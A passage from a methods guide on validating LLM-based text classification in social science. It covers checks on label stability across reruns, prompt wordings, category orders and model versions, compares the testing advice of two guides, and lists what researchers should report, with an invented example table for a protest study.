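### Checking whether the results are stable

Researchers can test how much the labels depend on arbitrary choices by rerunning the same prompt, rewording it, reordering the categories and switching to another model version.

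The researcher should first run the prompt several times to get a baseline for the other checks. In *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*, three runs of Gemma 4 on political advertisements had F1 scores of 0.5128, 0.5124 and 0.5144. Scores can be this close even when labels change between runs, because the changes can cancel out, so the researcher should also count how many items change label.

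To test the effect of rewording, the researcher might write three to five versions of the prompt and ask a colleague to confirm that they all set the same rules. A version that says "demonstration" and one that says "public gathering" may define different categories. Reversing the order of the categories requires no new wording, and it changed about a fifth of the answers in the test by He and colleagues.

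Suppose repeating the run changes 2% of the labels and reversing the order of the categories changes 12%. Chance would then explain only a small part of the 12%, and the researcher should check which labels changed. If most of them switched between NO PROTEST and PURPOSE NOT STATED, the prompt needs to distinguish those two categories more clearly. The researcher should make any revisions during development, but the same checks can show how much the study's findings vary after the prompt is frozen. The researcher calculates the share of peaceful protests with each version and reports the range.

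Stable labels can still be wrong. The same chapter reports that when classifying politicians' tweets as civil or uncivil, five combinations of model and prompt all mislabeled the same 298 tweets, or 10.3% of the dataset.

A new model version requires another validation even if the prompt stays the same. Reich and colleagues used one prompt to code the tone of company reports and got an alpha of 0.51 with Qwen 2.5 32B and 0.69 with Gemma 4 31B. Some commercial model names, such as those ending in "latest", refer to versions that developers update without notice, so a researcher should choose a fixed version where one exists. If the developer retires that version during coding, labels from before and after the change may not be comparable, and the safest option is to recode everything. Researchers can avoid this by using an open-weight model and saving a copy.

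### Where two guides differ

Fang et al. and Reich et al. both start from a codebook and test the model against human labels, but give different advice on testing.

| | Fang and colleagues | Reich and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Randomness | Temperature 0 and a fixed seed, with repeated runs as an option | At least five runs and a majority vote |
| Human labels | Separate parts for developing, choosing and evaluating | One sample for revising and validating, with new labels if revisions become extensive |
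| Acceptable agreement | A target set in advance to suit the study | An alpha of at least 0.67 counted as acceptable in their preliminary study |

Five runs may improve agreement with human labels only slightly. In Reich and colleagues' preliminary study, taking a majority vote raised alpha by about 0.01 on average, while comparing the model with labels that experts had agreed on, instead of labels from trained coders, raised it by 0.10. A team with a limited budget should therefore improve its reference labels first. Repeated runs also reduced the number of comments without a usable answer from about 0.9 to 0.15 per 100, and they can identify articles for a person to review. They may be the only option with models that don't accept a temperature setting.

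Fang and colleagues' advice on human labels is safer. Reich and colleagues developed two prompts on samples of party manifestos, revising each prompt twice. When they applied the prompts to the remaining manifestos, alpha went from 0.73 to 0.74 for one and from 0.69 to 0.67 for the other, so a few careful revisions did little harm. But for the company reports, they used all the paragraphs both to revise the prompt and to score it, so there is no independent check of the 0.69 for those reports.

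The drawback of the three-part split is the amount of labelling it requires. A final set of 300 articles means labelling 1,000 to 1,500 in total. A researcher who compares only two or three prompts could reasonably use a smaller middle part and put more labels into the final evaluation, which would make the reported error rate more precise.

### What to report

Readers need enough detail to repeat the coding and judge its errors. *Arti-"fickle" Intelligence* (2025) asks political and social scientists to report the exact models, dates, mode of access, settings and prompts, along with evidence that the model did the task faithfully. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) says researchers who replace people with a model should justify doing so and report how well the model and people agree. GUIDE-LLM, a checklist for behavioural science,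 calls for separate entries when a study uses several models for different purposes. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) includes a completed copy.

The table shows what a report on the protest study might contain. The results are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | Exact version, how the team accessed it and the dates of all runs |
| Prompt | Full text of the frozen prompt, including examples and the order of the labels |
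| Settings | Reasoning level, temperature if available, length limit, schema and whether software enforced it |
| Prompts tried | 14 in development and 3 in the comparison, with the text and score of each |
| Random validation sample | 300 articles: 273 correct, 15 wrong but valid, 2 invalid, 10 abstentions |
| Planted items | 150 missing texts: 144 labelled TEXT MISSING, 6 given another label |
| Human check | Two trained coders worked independently before seeing the model's answers, with an alpha of 0.84 |
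| Stability | Labels changed and range of the main estimate across runs, wordings and category orders |

The report should also explain how the team handled refusals and unusable answers. Desai and colleagues describe one paper that discarded posts when they triggered a content filter and another that repeated its requests until the model returned a number. Discarding filtered text can bias the results. For example, if articles about violent protests trigger the filter more often, discarding them would make protests look more peaceful than they were. Only four of the 27 papers explained how they turned the model's output into data, and the researchers reported no validation for eight of the 50 tasks.

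Baumann and colleagues want researchers to report every model, version, prompt and setting they tested. *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* notes that researchers are not expected to report every prompt and are not used to doing so, which allows honest error and selective reporting. Keeping a complete record takes little effort if a program does it. Fang and colleagues provide code that saves each prompt with its settings and the model's answer. Researchers can publish this record as a supplement after removing personal data and copyrighted text.

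A log of what the researchers tried doesn't prove that they chose the prompt before seeing the findings. Preregistration, which means publicly recording the plan in advance, helps show that they did. Baumann and colleagues recommend registering the hypotheses, the statistical tests, the planned sensitivity checks and the criteria for choosing models, prompts and settings. The exact prompt may not exist when the study begins, so a team can register the selection criteria first and add the frozen prompt before coding the full collection. If the team later has to change the prompt, it can report the findings from both versions.
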